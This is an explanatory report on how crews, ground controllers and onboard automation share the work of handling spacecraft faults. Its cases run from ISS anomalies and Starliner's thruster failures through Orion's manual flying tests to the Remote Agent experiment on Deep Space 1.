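An earlier figure seems to contradict the table. Wu and colleagues open their paper by saying that 67 anomalies between 2000 and 2018 required urgent diagnosis, about twice the 33 above, but they later give 33 significant incidents for 2002 to 2019. In the later *Extreme Problem Solving*, McTigue, Parisi and colleagues clear up most of the confusion by describing the 67 as high-priority anomalies of all kinds, only some of which were vehicle incidents needing urgent diagnosis. Wu and colleagues seem to have applied the narrower description to the whole group in their opening. The group has since grown to 68.

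McTigue and colleagues, however, counted 18 urgent incidents rather than 33. The most likely explanation is that the researchers later used broader criteria. An incident counted toward the 33 if an engineering expert judged that it affected a critical system, used up an essential resource, or had no set procedure and could do harm quickly. The rate of 1.7 a year therefore depends partly on judgement, and the count of 18 would give about one a year.

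Buckland and colleagues also report a higher rate when the station was new, at three to four urgent incidents a year. If incidents occur at random, the station's average of 1.7 a year implies a 13% chance of at least one in any 30 days, and 3.5 a year implies 25%. These figures agree with the estimate of "greater than 10%" for a 30-day mission in Wu, Parisi and colleagues (2024), *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles*. A three-year Mars mission would have about five such incidents at the station's average rate, and nine to twelve if the early rate persisted. A Mars ship might have fewer because it would be much smaller than the station, but it would also be new, which could raise the rate.

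These figures count how often people urgently had to work out what was wrong. They give only an upper limit on how many incidents would have ended badly without the ground team.

### June 2007: three computers and one wire

The Russian part of the station had two sets of three redundant computers, which controlled its thrusters and much of its life-support equipment. On 13 June 2007, while the Shuttle *Atlantis* was visiting and its crew was activating new solar arrays, all six computers lost power. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007), by James Oberg, who had worked in NASA's mission control for 22 years, reconstructs what happened from internal NASA documents.

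The station could no longer use its own thrusters to hold the orientation that keeps sunlight on its solar panels. Gyroscopes in the American section and the thrusters on *Atlantis* took over. The equipment that managed the station's air also stopped, but NASA said the crew's air and water were in no immediate danger, according to Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007). The failure would therefore have taken days rather than minutes to cause harm, largely because a Shuttle was docked.

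Russian officials first blamed "dirty" electrical power from the new arrays, because the failure had coincided with them. Another theory was that the enlarged station was picking up too much charge as it moved through the Earth's magnetic field. The European Space Agency (ESA), whose contractor had developed the computers, also suspected an outside event beyond what the computers could withstand.

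Engineers and crew worked around the clock on 14 and 15 June. They suspected that false commands were coming from a device that monitored the power supply, so the cosmonauts Fyodor Yurchikhin and Oleg Kotov used jumper cables to bypass it on two of the three channels. Four of the six computers restarted and stayed on overnight. The crew then reloaded the software and brought the Russian systems back one by one.

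The computers were working, but nobody knew why they had failed or whether they would fail again. Over the following weeks the cosmonauts took apart the boxes and cabling. They found nothing with their instruments, but they saw and felt that connector pins from the power monitor were wet and corroded. Tests showed that one wire had short-circuited. It carried a "power off" command to all three channels, to protect the computers by shutting them down during a dangerous surge. The short had sent that command when there was no surge.

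The water had probably come from a nearby dehumidifier, which was faulty and kept switching on and off. It released bursts of moisture, which condensed on cables chilled by a stream of cold air.

This was a common-cause failure in which a safety device shut down the computers, and a fourth computer on the same wire would have shut down with them. The jumper cables worked because they kept the false command from reaching the computers, but they also removed the protection against a real surge.

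In August, while another Shuttle held the station steady, the cosmonauts installed new boxes that a cargo ship had brought. One of the new cables was 40 centimetres too short, so they inspected the old one, found no corrosion and kept it. They also made a barrier against the cold out of a surplus reference book and grey tape.

Oberg thought the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal. This is plausible for a ship with no other way of controlling its orientation. Judging by the repair, a radio delay would hardly have mattered, since the investigation took two days to find a workaround and weeks to find the cause. The workaround also used cables already on board. But a Mars crew would have had no docked Shuttle and no delivery of new computers.

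### A faster failure, and a prepared response that made it worse

Six years later the station had a failure that left much less time to respond. On 11 December 2013 one of the two external cooling loops, which carry heat away in liquid ammonia, became too cold, and software shut down its pump. Six alarms sounded in the first minute and more than 30 in the first half hour. Neither loop could cool the whole station alone, so about half the equipment was in danger of overheating. If the other loop had failed too, the station would have lost all its cooling.

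Houston told the crew that it was responding and that they should carry on working. One controller began the pump restart procedure, which had to start within minutes, while others decided which equipment to switch off and which to move to the remaining loop. About half an hour in, they saw that the restarted loop was still too cold. A valve they had commanded to stop the ammonia from passing through the radiators had jammed. After days of trying to fix the valve by remote command, NASA had astronauts replace the whole pump module on spacewalks.

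Derkowski later led an investigation into a near miss during this response. Some of the ground team's pre-planned steps had stopped the flow of water through a heat exchanger, where the station's internal water loop transfers heat to the ammonia. The exchanger came very close to freezing. If it had burst, toxic ammonia could have entered the cabin. The steps relied on a mistaken assumption from the station's design phase that setting up the systems correctly would rule out this danger.

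Here the operators added to the risk by following the plan, and software following it would have done the same. The investigation led NASA to change both its procedures and the automatic recovery steps in the station's software.

A large team can also agree on the wrong answer. On 9 July 2013 the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano came back from a spacewalk with water in his helmet. The crew assumed his drink bag had leaked, and the ground team accepted this. A week later he went out in the same suit, and about 1.5 litres of water collected in the helmet, covering his eyes and nose. He found the airlock largely from memory. Investigators concluded that if somebody had challenged the drink-bag theory, controllers would probably have realised they needed to find the cause before the second spacewalk.

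### Moving the work off the ground

When Earth and Mars are far apart, a radio signal can take 20 minutes or more to travel between them, so a crew would wait at least 40 minutes for an answer from Houston. Robotic probes routinely operate with such delays, but no crew has ever had to. NASA calls its research on this problem Earth-independent operations. The table follows a scheme in Shu-Chieh Wu's 2025 presentation *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, which shows how jobs would pass to the crew as the round-trip delay grows.

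| Round-trip delay | What passes to the crew | What the ground still does |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 seconds (the station today) | Little beyond hands-on work | Commands the vehicle, guides the crew, helps with decisions, solves problems |
| About 3 seconds (Apollo) | Piloting | Guides the crew, helps with decisions, solves problems |
| 5–10 seconds | Complex tasks without live guidance, such as assembly on a spacewalk | Helps with decisions, solves problems |
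| 1–5 minutes | Urgent decisions, such as restarting a critical system | Solves problems |
| About 10 minutes or more | Managing the state of the vehicle, including urgent faults of unknown cause | Analysis and strategy |

The boundaries are rough. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues point out in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* that there are no data from real missions for delays above three seconds. They estimated the boundaries by reviewing Apollo and station incidents and asking when help from the ground would have come too late.

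Even a communication delay of a few seconds can matter. Crews near the Moon will have delays of about 5 to 14 seconds, longer than on Apollo because a communications network will relay their signals. After the explosion on Apollo 13, controllers thought a fuel cell in the main spacecraft had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and transfer navigation data to it, and the normal transfer procedure took about 20 minutes. Controllers in Houston shortened the procedure on the spot, reading out steps and answering questions from three astronauts at once. Parisi and colleagues think this exchange might have broken down with a delay of 5 to 14 seconds. At Mars distances, the power could have run out before the first message reached Earth.

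In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, the same group (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues) uses a thought experiment to replay the 2013 cooling failure on a flight to Mars. A crew of four handles the first two hours. Two astronauts restart the pump, one carrying out the procedure and the other checking, as controllers do in Houston. The other two sort through the alarms and decide what to switch off. Somebody then has to notice that the loop is still too cold and test the valve. Controllers in Houston would not send commands for this, because their readings would be 20 minutes old and they would wait another 40 minutes to see the result. Ground teams would still study the valve's history and plan the repair. The researchers call their timeline optimistic because the crew gets everything right.

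Four astronauts cannot be trained to do the work of 80 specialists. Wu puts the present ratio at ten months of training for each month in space, which would mean 30 years of training for a three-year mission. Experts in flight operations think a Mars crew should train for its mission for at most two years. One alternative is a larger crew. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun wanted at least 70 people for the journey, about the number of flight controllers NASA now uses for the station, but current plans assume a crew of about four to six.

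### What software could take over

Under Vera's plan, onboard systems would automate as much as is safely possible, the crew would handle what those systems can't, and Earth would manage everything that isn't urgent. Monitoring is the most obvious job to automate, because a crew of four could not watch everything the consoles show.

Frank describes programs that already do parts of the controllers' work. In one demonstration on the station, an operator started up a rack of experiments with a single action. The software issued 59 commands and checked 236 items of data, doing the job of three flight controllers. Another program, which NASA tested with data from its Orion capsule, ran on a laptop and could detect about 3,500 kinds of failure by checking some 2,500 measurements every second. Its model covered failures that engineers had identified beforehand. The program would help sort out a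 flood of alarms, but a person would still have to diagnose any failure missing from the model.

McTigue and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "Mission control in a box" was not an option, because people were better at solving new problems than the technology available then. In a 2025 presentation, Wu listed intelligent systems that can solve unanticipated problems among the hardest remaining challenges. Wu also warned that automation designed without considering how people will work with it can add to a crew's workload when something goes wrong. Vera lists a way to stop the automation from acting among the things the crew would need.

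### Experiments with delay and independence

NASA has tested crews and controllers with artificial communication delays in mock spacecraft on Earth. In one test that Frank describes, a crew in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock living module, handled routine tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies. The delays were 1.2 to 5 seconds to represent the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars. Crew and controllers went through each combination of scenario and delay twice, once with methods like the station's and once with added planning and fault-management software, better displays and rules for delayed conversation. Mental workload generally rose with the delay for both groups. These additions reduced workload and made coordination easier. The test did not cover the longest delays at Mars, which exceed 300 seconds.

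A seven-month trial on the station tested whether astronauts could run equipment without help from the ground. They managed a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops on 22 occasions, using software that detected faults and proposed plans. The researchers could check the right answer only for the analyser, where the crew and software together had an 88% success rate. An error rate of about one in eight would be alarming for life support. The astronauts were new to a job that specialists normally do, but the analyser was also much simpler than a cooling loop, and its software handled only 22 items of data and 70 possible faults.

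Another study on the station delayed communications with crew members as they worked. Wu and colleagues describe its limits in a 2024 memorandum. NASA's operations managers worried that complex tasks could be dangerous under delay, so the researchers had to negotiate which tasks to use. Telemetry also still reached the ground in real time, which it would not do from Mars. The managers' caution is understandable, but as a result the study left out the situations in which delay should matter most.

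Parisi and colleagues find that few studies have used the 5- to 14-second delays expected on lunar missions, or have combined a 40-minute round-trip delay with failures as complex and urgent as real ones. The experiments support the claims that delay makes the work harder and that software and better procedures help, but they do not yet show whether a crew of four could have coped with the December 2013 failure.

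### Why NASA rates the risk as high

NASA keeps a list of about 30 risks to people in space and rates each by likelihood and consequence. Buckland and colleagues describe one of these as the risk that astronauts with less help from the ground will fail to keep their spacecraft working. NASA rates this risk red, or high, for missions to lunar orbit or the Moon's surface and for any mission to Mars. The detailed reasoning for the rating excludes lunar missions of less than 30 days, on which ground controllers can still deal with most malfunctions.

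The likelihood of a serious malfunction is above 10% even on short missions close to Earth. The rating rises with distance because the same malfunction is more likely to kill the crew when help, spare parts and a way home are further away. Stations in Earth orbit can get supplies fairly quickly, and their crews can return within hours. A Mars crew three or four weeks into its trip would need about a year to get back.

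Buckland and colleagues want spacecraft that crews can repair component by component, because replacing a whole unit to fix one bad part wastes scarce spares. They also recommend putting ground controllers' engineering data on board and writing procedures that crews can follow without someone in Houston monitoring them.

### Twenty-one days alone

NASA planned Gateway as a small station near the Moon that astronauts would have used for only a few months a year. Frank reports that it would have had to operate for up to 21 days with nobody on board and no communication with the ground.

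This requirement is demanding, although an empty station is easier to look after in one respect, because a failure in the air supply is no longer an emergency. A program called the Vehicle System Manager was to plan the station's activities, share out power and respond to faults. In an early demonstration with a partly simulated habitat, similar software monitored 208 measurements and could respond to 159 faults, but the simulated period was only 55 minutes, far short of 21 days. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* describes later work on the unexpected loss of contact with Earth. The software would build its response from simpler actions, so engineers could add complex behaviour even when they had little time to change the flight software.

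NASA said on 24 March 2026 that it would "pause Gateway in its current form" and concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface. The Space Review called this one of the least surprising parts of the announcement, because the previous year's budget had already targeted the station for cancellation. In April NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on the habitat module, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026).

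NASA's inspector general found widespread corrosion in the module and projected that Gateway would not have been operational until at least 2032. Cost, delay and the change of destination explain the decision. These accounts give no sign that the 21-day requirement had proved impossible to meet, but it was never tested in space.

In August 2026 NASA and Northrop Grumman announced that they would repurpose the habitat hardware for three demonstration missions on the lunar surface. The equipment will have to survive the lunar night, and the missions are meant to develop autonomy, among other technologies. NASA has not given launch dates, but says the missions will begin during the first phase of its Moon base programme, which runs into 2029.

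## Starliner and Orion: taking manual control of capsules that fly themselves

NASA's astronauts now travel in capsules that can complete a flight without anyone touching the controls. When NASA began paying companies to carry its crews to the International Space Station, it required their capsules to be capable of fully automatic flight. Its safety rules also require that crews be able to take over and fly by hand.

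Two recent flights show what manual control can add. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner, with two astronauts on board, lost part of its ability to manoeuvre close to the International Space Station. In April 2026 four astronauts took turns flying Orion, NASA's capsule for journeys to the Moon, manually, although they did not need to.

### What the rules require

Human-rating is NASA's process for establishing that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people. The technical rules are in a NASA standard (2023), and NASA carried them over unchanged from an older directive.

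A crewed spacecraft must survive at least one failure without a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a death, a permanent disability, or the loss of a major part of the vehicle that could lead to either. Designers and safety analysts decide which functions need more protection. The main structure is exempt if it has enough extra strength. Emergency equipment doesn't count as a backup, because a fire can outgrow an extinguisher, and an escape system pulls the crew away from an exploding rocket only after the catastrophe has happened.

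The standard also treats operators as a possible source of failure. The spacecraft must survive at least one mistaken action by the crew or by someone in a control centre, even if a part has already failed. It must also be able to limit the harm from dangerous software behaviour, because proving that complex software will never behave dangerously is very difficult.

Four further rules deal with human control:

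- The crew must be able to monitor and operate any system where this is necessary for the mission, or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. NASA's reason is that crews improve a system's performance in many situations.
- The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including an automatic abort, unless the switch to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.
- The crew must be able to control the spacecraft's path and attitude (the direction it points) by hand. NASA allows an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of the climb, where the limits are so tight that a pilot could only follow the computer's guidance anyway.
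- People elsewhere, usually in mission control, must be able to operate the spacecraft remotely, because the crew will sometimes be unavailable.

Manual control can be more or less independent of the automation. The most robust kind gives the crew a separate flight control system that bypasses the faulty one. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the automated guidance and command the flight control system directly. Choosing from options that the guidance software offers does not qualify. With the minimum version, the pilot's commands still go through flight control software to the same thrusters, so it helps if the guidance is wrong but cannot make a failed thruster fire.

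For launch, the rules divide the work between people and automation partly by how soon a failure would take effect. The spacecraft must start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a person would be too slow. The crew and ground control must each be able to start an abort too, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

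An older NASA briefing on the history of these rules lists fault tolerance and manual control among the few requirements that cause most of the arguments. NASA's position was that it should prescribe some features, rather than only set a reliability target and let designers decide how to meet it, because nobody can validate the reliability analysis. Under the 2023 standard, calculated probabilities are likewise only part of the case for safety. This caution is reasonable because such calculations depend heavily on the share of common-cause failures, which designers rarely know well.

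### Five thrusters near the station

Barry "Butch" Wilmore and Sunita Williams launched on 5 June 2024 on Starliner's first crewed flight. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) says they flew the capsule by hand for about two hours on launch day as a planned test. They took manual control again for about an hour during the final approach on the day of docking.

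During the approach, Starliner's fault-handling software (FDIR) shut off five of the 28 small thrusters on the service module, the section behind the crew cabin that holds most of the propulsion. The software had classed them as "failed off", meaning they were not delivering the commanded thrust.

To dock, a spacecraft must control six degrees of freedom, which are movement along three axes and rotation about them. Starliner could no longer move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw had deteriorated. According to the investigation report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), it could not dock unless some of its failed thrusters started working again.

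Wilmore held the capsule in position by hand. Williams watched the system displays and, with the procedures open, talked him through the next steps. She told the USS Constitution Museum she recognised at once that this was not one of their usual anomalies. They put aside why it was happening and worked out what they had lost.

NASA's flight rules, which it writes before a mission so that nobody has to debate decisions under pressure, called for Starliner to give up the approach. Controllers in Houston decided to try to recover the thrusters first. They told Wilmore to take his hands off the controls, then reset the thrusters remotely. R&D World reports that it took two resets to restore enough of them. Four of the five thrusters eventually came back. Starliner then returned to automatic mode and docked itself, according to Xataka On's *Once-Stranded Astronaut Says That NASA Went Against the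 Protocol to Save Them*.

The investigators approved of the decision to continue because they judged that backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk. SpaceQ (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator when the report came out, said the flight rules were "appropriately challenged". "We almost did have a really terrible day," said Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner* (2026).

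Software that followed the flight rules exactly would have tried to retreat using the remaining thrusters. This is fairly good evidence for having people who can depart from a plan, though the investigators already knew that the resets had worked when they judged the decision. Now that engineers know about this failure, they could program a similar recovery into the software, but the controllers were able to try it before anyone had programmed it.

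The case for the pilot is harder to assess. Wilmore kept the capsule steady while the ground team prepared the resets, but it is uncertain whether the software could have done the same with the same thrusters. Houston sent the commands that restored control, and this depended on a radio link with almost no delay, which a crew on the way to Mars would not have.

Boeing's July 2024 account is much calmer. Wilmore called the handling impressive even with five thrusters offline, and said he had been tempted to give the capsule a "one" in the manual tests. That is the top score on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how easily a vehicle handles. NASA requires a score of one to three, but only when no failure has degraded the spacecraft's controls. Wilmore's praise is hard to reconcile with a loss of forward movement, unless he was describing a different part of the approach.

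### Why the other thrusters did not help

Starliner had plenty of thrusters left, but a spare is useful only if it can push in the direction the vehicle needs. The failed thrusters also shared the same design and propellants and worked in similar heat.

The investigators gave two most probable direct causes, both involving the oxidizer, the chemical that supplies oxygen to burn a thruster's fuel. First, the oxidizer became so hot that some of it turned to vapour in the lines, so less of it reached the thruster. Second, the Teflon seal on the poppet, the moving part of the oxidizer valve, had bulged and narrowed the passage. The two problems could reinforce each other, because a narrow passage lowers the pressure beyond it, and a hot liquid boils more easily at lower pressure. More thrusters of the same type in the same place would probably have had the same trouble.

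FDIR worked as its designers intended, but this made matters worse. Shutting off one weak thruster does little harm if those near it work well, and it prevents the spacecraft from relying on the weak one. But FDIR shut off five, which left the spacecraft unable to move in one direction, although four of the five could still work. A weak thruster may be much better than none, and the controllers could consider the state of the whole vehicle when deciding whether to use one.

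According to SpaceQ's summary, the investigators found that manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the thruster shutdowns, even though a pilot who keeps correcting a capsule's position may fire the thrusters more often and heat them up. They listed the demands of the guidance, navigation and control system as a factor. This system turns commands from a pilot or autopilot into individual thruster firings, so heavy use of the thrusters was a problem whoever was flying.

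The thrusters were only one of four propulsion problems in the report:

| System | What went wrong | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Service module thrusters | Five shut off during the approach; four recovered | Oxidizer partly turning to vapour; bulging valve seals |
| Helium supply, which pushes propellant to the thrusters | Leaks in seven of eight manifolds (branching sets of pipes) | Seals damaged by oxidizer; poorly fitting O-rings |
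| Crew module thrusters | One failed during the return to Earth | Leading theory: corrosion by an acid that formed from leftover propellant and carbon dioxide |
| Deorbit burn, which brings the capsule out of orbit | Could not survive two failures, as the requirements demanded | A design flaw dating from early development |

The helium leaks are an even clearer example of common-cause failure than the thruster failures, since nearly every manifold leaked. The deorbit flaw is a different kind of problem, because Starliner's design didn't provide the redundancy its requirements called for. Nobody identified this until shortly before the 2024 launch, although the flaw had been present on both earlier uncrewed test flights.

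### Starliner with nobody on board

Starliner's first test flight, in December 2019, had already shown how an automated capsule can go wrong while its hardware is working. The capsule read the time from its rocket too early in the countdown, so its mission clock was about 11 hours off. After separation, the software acted as though the flight had reached a different stage, skipping the burn that should have put the capsule into orbit and using so much propellant on small corrections that Starliner could no longer reach the station.

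Controllers tried to step in, but an unreliable radio link delayed their commands. They eventually got the capsule into a stable orbit. Engineers then found a second error, in the software for discarding the service module before re-entry. The module could have bumped into the crew capsule after separation. They sent up a correction a few hours before the landing, which went well.

Extra computers running the same program would have had the same wrong time and the same faulty sequence. A crew might have noticed that the orbital burn hadn't happened and started it by hand, but they would probably have seen no sign of the faulty sequence until the two modules separated. Finding it required people with access to the code and enough time to check it while the spacecraft was in orbit.

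NASA classed the flight's anomalies as a "high visibility close call" and planned an assessment of Boeing's workplace culture before any crew flew.

After the docking, NASA and Boeing spent the summer of 2024 reviewing flight data and testing thrusters on the ground. NASA then decided to bring Starliner back without Wilmore and Williams. The return in September, 93 days after launch, was more successful. The capsule undocked, left orbit and landed in New Mexico automatically while controllers supervised.

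On the way down, one of the crew module's thrusters failed to fire, leaving only one working thruster for that axis of control. Losing that one too "would have resulted in a loss of crew", according to the report, had anyone been aboard. Starliner landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the trip, but leaving them behind was not a mistake, because the capsule finished its descent one failure away from disaster and nobody had predicted this fault.

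Automation improved safety here because NASA could get the damaged capsule away from the station with no one aboard, which would have been impossible if the capsule had needed a pilot. People still had to decide whether to do this, and they took most of the summer to decide.

Wilmore and Williams came home in March 2025 on a Crew Dragon, a capsule built by Boeing's competitor SpaceX. They had expected the trip to last about ten days, but it took 286.

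### How the managers decided

An independent team began investigating in February 2025 and finished that November. NASA released the team's 312-page report, partly redacted, on 19 February 2026 and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which includes the losses of the shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Nobody was hurt on Starliner, but the category also covers expensive damage and unexpected loss of control.

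The investigators traced the technical faults to three root causes, all organisational. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and so knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and its thrusters operated outside the conditions for which it had qualified them. NASA's commercial crew programme wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted greater risk.

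Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters could get hotter than their qualification limits, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. Isaacman said investigators of those flights often stopped short of finding the direct cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then launched a crew without resolving the heating problem.

Having two providers was a form of dissimilar redundancy, meaning that if a design flaw grounded one capsule, the other could still carry crews. This worked as intended in 2025, when Crew Dragon brought Starliner's astronauts home. But in trying to secure this backup, managers accepted a capsule that Isaacman called "less reliable for crew survival" than other crewed vehicles. If an organisation lowers its standards to get a second design, that design adds less safety than it appears to.

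Managers also handled the decision about the crew's return badly, although they had far more time than the controllers did during the approach. The roles of the commercial crew programme, the station programme and Boeing overlapped, so it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Meetings had no published agendas, and people attended all of them because they feared missing the one where the decision would be made. Technical teams said they had too little time to evaluate data. Some of the 66 people interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Several complained of frustrating or unprofessional communication, and one recalled yelling in meetings.

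Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, argued that part of the trouble came from not declaring a mishap or close call soon after docking. A declaration would have made it much clearer who was responsible for deciding how the crew got home. The controllers who reset the thrusters had a clear chain of command, though they had only minutes to act. Managers spent much of the weeks they had on disputes that a clearer procedure could have prevented, but they still reached a cautious decision.

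Boeing is replacing the valves in all 12 crew module thrusters and redesigning the poppets in the service module, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). It is also adding a faster data recorder to measure thruster performance more precisely, which should help people diagnose the next fault. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives January 2027 as the date for the next flight, which will carry cargo but no crew. Controllers will work the thrusters hard to test the repairs. If that goes well, astronauts could fly on Starliner again in mid-2028.

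### Orion's turn at manual flying

Artemis II, the first crewed flight around the Moon since Apollo, launched on 1 April 2026. Software controls its Orion capsule's large engine burns and most of its other flying. The crew had to test manual control because Orion will need to dock with a lunar lander on later missions, and a crew may have to take over if the automation fails.

The main test began about three hours into the flight, after Orion separated from its rocket's upper stage. The crew turned the capsule around and used the spent stage, which carried a target about two feet wide, as a stand-in for another spacecraft. For about 70 minutes they approached it and backed away by hand while controllers in Houston monitored Orion's systems. Orion then moved off with an automated burn, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*. The pilot, Victor Glover, called Orion a "nice vehicle" in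 Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors*. He reported that he could see very small motions through the docking camera and that the capsule's movements were tight and well balanced.

On the fourth day, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew the capsule for 41 minutes. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4* says they tried two thruster modes, one with six degrees of freedom and one with three. The commander, Reid Wiseman, and Glover were due to repeat the test on the way home. CBS News' *Artemis II astronauts head for home, wrapping up final tests and experiments* reports that NASA wanted results from both pilots and non-pilots because it was considering opening the commander and pilot positions to a wider range of astronauts.

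In the final session, the crew would have centred a target in a window and then turned Orion's tail towards the Sun, a position that helps to manage its temperature and power supply, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 8* (2026). Flight controllers cancelled the session to investigate a pressure problem in the oxidizer system. They wanted to run a propulsion test, which required the capsule to hold a steady attitude that hand flying would have disturbed, according to Starlust's *Artemis II mission update*.

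The completed tests show that a crew can fly a fully working Orion precisely near a target that isn't manoeuvring. They provide little evidence about whether a crew could take over after a serious failure. NASA would be very unlikely to cause such a failure deliberately a few hours into a Moon flight, so that evidence has to come from simulators or from accidents such as Starliner's.

### Who dealt with Orion's faults

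The pressure problem involved helium, which Orion, like Starliner, uses to push propellant to its engines. NASA knew of a small leak before launch and accepted it. Kshatriya explained in Starlust's *Will the helium leak in Orion affect Artemis II's re-entry?* that once Orion had set off for the Moon, it could have completed the mission without any more helium. The tanks already held enough pressure for the remaining small course corrections.

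The leak was about ten times worse in flight than on the ground. Dicht notes in *Artemis II Mission Day 8 Recap April 8* that Orion has two interconnected oxidizer manifolds and can isolate either if it develops a problem. Still, nobody repaired the leak during the mission. The ground team measured it during the flight because Orion discards its service module before re-entry and the valves burn up with it. Kshatriya expected the results to lead to an extensive redesign.

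How dangerous this was depends on the mission. According to The Space Review's *Opening the path to the lunar surface* (2026), none of the flight's problems threatened the crew. But Perfil's *El comandante Reid Weisman reveló que Artemis II afrontó "un problema muy serio"* (2026) reports that Wiseman said in July the leak could have been a very serious problem. Both can be right, because Artemis II looped around the Moon and needed only minor burns to get home, while a capsule that enters lunar orbit needs much more from its engines to leave. Kshatriya said the valves would have to hold pressure properly for such a mission, which NASA plans for 2028.

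The crew received a more urgent alarm, for a suspected cabin leak, about 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. Glover's view was that the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). The mission continued, but the incident shows how much the value of human judgement can depend on when an alarm sounds.

The toilet took up more of the crew's attention. According to NASA, a fault light began blinking on the first day, and the astronauts got the toilet working again with help from controllers who studied its data. Later, the line that dumps urine overboard had problems. Engineers were still looking for the cause after the landing, when they could examine the hardware.

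As Orion entered the atmosphere on 10 April, hot gas around it blocked radio signals for six minutes. Rick Henfling, the flight director for re-entry, said that controllers wanted to see data and advise the crew during the blackout but could do neither. They had calculated when it would start and end, and took the return of contact on time as a sign that Orion was "flying itself correctly". The capsule splashed down 2.9 miles from its target, according to the first assessment by NASA (2026).

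## Deep-space probes and the ground network that serves them

Space probes come closer than any other spacecraft to operating without people. They have no crew, and radio signals take too long for anyone on Earth to steer them. Engineers who send a command to Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, wait almost two days for the result. Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and was still working in the 2020s, so a spacecraft can survive for decades with nobody at the controls. Its long life doesn't show that it could have survived without people looking after it.

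### What a probe does alone

Some jobs have to be automatic because commands from Earth would arrive too late. A landing on Mars takes about seven minutes, and when NASA's Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, it was on the ground before the first signal from the top of the atmosphere reached Earth. On the way down, it compared camera images with a stored map to work out where it was, then steered towards a safe spot. People had made the map and marked the hazards on it.

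Driving also combines human planning with onboard control. Rover drivers on Earth choose a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA. Between waypoints, software called AutoNav steers around obstacles, but it can use only what is visible from the rover and can't plan far ahead.

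A probe needs less attention during the cruise between planets. Hera, a European probe launched toward a pair of asteroids in October 2024, had a flight control team of about seven, who usually contacted it twice a week, according to ESA's *Cruise Control* (2026).

Much of what a probe does between contacts is scripted. As Freed, Bonasso and colleagues explain in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, the traditional way to command a probe is with a list of timed steps, such as turning a thruster on at one moment and off two seconds later. If conditions differ from what the list's writers expected, the spacecraft abandons the list and goes into safe mode until operators on Earth send a new one.

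A probe in safe mode typically turns its solar panels to the Sun, and it can stay that way for days or weeks. Deep Space 1, an experimental NASA probe, went into safe mode on 6 May 1999. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the spacecraft's team needed about a week to recover it completely.

### Software in charge of Deep Space 1

That week came out of the time for a more ambitious test. The Remote Agent was an artificial intelligence program that could plan a spacecraft's activities and deal with failures. Operators gave it goals, such as photographing certain asteroids within a certain period, and left the details to the program. It had four parts:

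- The mission manager picked out the goals for the next stretch of the flight.
- The planner turned those goals into a schedule that respected the spacecraft's limits.
- The executive broke the schedule down into commands and sent them.
- The diagnosis program compared the spacecraft's readings with a model of how its parts should behave, worked out what had failed and recommended a repair.

If no repair worked, the executive stopped the plan, tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and asked for a new plan.

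NASA originally intended the program to have full control for the whole mission. Freed and colleagues write that it got only partial control, during a two-week period when nothing critical was happening. Ground controllers or the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could also disable it with a single command.

Testing was difficult because the program could produce plans that nobody had seen before. The most realistic test equipment ran no faster than real time and was in high demand, so the team could run only ten tests on it in four weeks. They ran most of their tests on simpler simulators, where they found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. As the flight approached, they became reluctant to fix anything, because each fix changed software they had already tested. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. The board often chose to leave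 a bug in place and design the experiment to avoid triggering it.

The Remote Agent took control on 17 May. Over the whole experiment it faced four failures, which engineers simulated but which looked real to the program. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes its responses:

| Simulated failure | What the Remote Agent did |
|---|---|
| A camera would not switch off | Made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using |
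| An electronics unit stopped working | Reactivated it |
| A sensor gave a false reading | Recognised that the sensor was at fault and the device it measured was healthy |
| A thruster would not fire | Switched to a different set of thrusters |

All four responses were correct. About 20 hours into the first run, however, the program failed to turn off the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a fault called a deadlock. This could happen only if one got ahead of the other at the wrong moment, and the programmers had left out the code that would have prevented it.

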